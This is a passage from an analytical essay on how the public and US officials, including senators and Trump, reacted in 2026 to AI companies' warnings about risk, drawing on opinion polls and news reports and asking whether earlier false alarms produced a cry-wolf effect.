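But worries about jobs don't easily explain why 73% of people are concerned about human survival. Some people may also fear for their jobs because of the AI companies' own warnings. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had again warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after the company restricted access to Mythos.

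In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, even though the restricted release of Mythos, the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had all happened in between. Few of those events affected most people's daily lives, so asking about human survival in both polls would have been a better test of their effect on opinion.

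Several causes together explain the polls better than any single one. Ordinary concerns such as jobs probably explain most of the unease about AI in daily life, and warnings may have added to the fear of extinction, mainly among liberals. Distrust of AI companies clearly has not led most people to dismiss the danger.

A single poll can show that people hold two opinions, but not which came first or what they would have thought if the companies had said nothing. Rising concern would not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because concern might have risen further without earlier false alarms. To find out, researchers could interview the same people before and after a major warning, as Bangerter and colleagues did in Switzerland during the flu pandemic, and ask them who had given the warning and whether they remembered earlier ones.

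### What officials made of the warnings

Officials can act on a warning in ways that most of the public can't, but researchers know much less about officials' opinions than about the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, a survey of 690 local officials, mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. Neither study covers the national politicians who would decide whether to slow AI development.

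Some members of Congress took the September warnings at face value. Bernie Sanders cited the companies' own staff when he promised a bill to pause development. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted another senator, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Sanders already criticized large companies, so his support doesn't show that the warnings changed his mind.

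Trump at first rejected the warnings, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. In early November, Reuters reported, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg.

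Trump's tone changed more than his position. In September he cited competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown, and in November competing with China was still his condition for accepting guardrails. Public opinion may explain his softer tone. In the AP-NORC poll, published in October as the midterm elections approached, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump may also have learned more about the risks, and his public remarks don't show which of these mattered.

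There is no good evidence that earlier false alarms made officials more sceptical. People who call a warning a "hoax" are accusing someone of deliberate deception, not of having been wrong before. David Sacks also questioned Anthropic's motives when he accused it of regulatory capture. A better forecasting record would not answer either complaint. Interviewers could ask legislators and their staff which warnings they remember, from GPT-2 onwards, and whether those warnings affected how the legislators voted.
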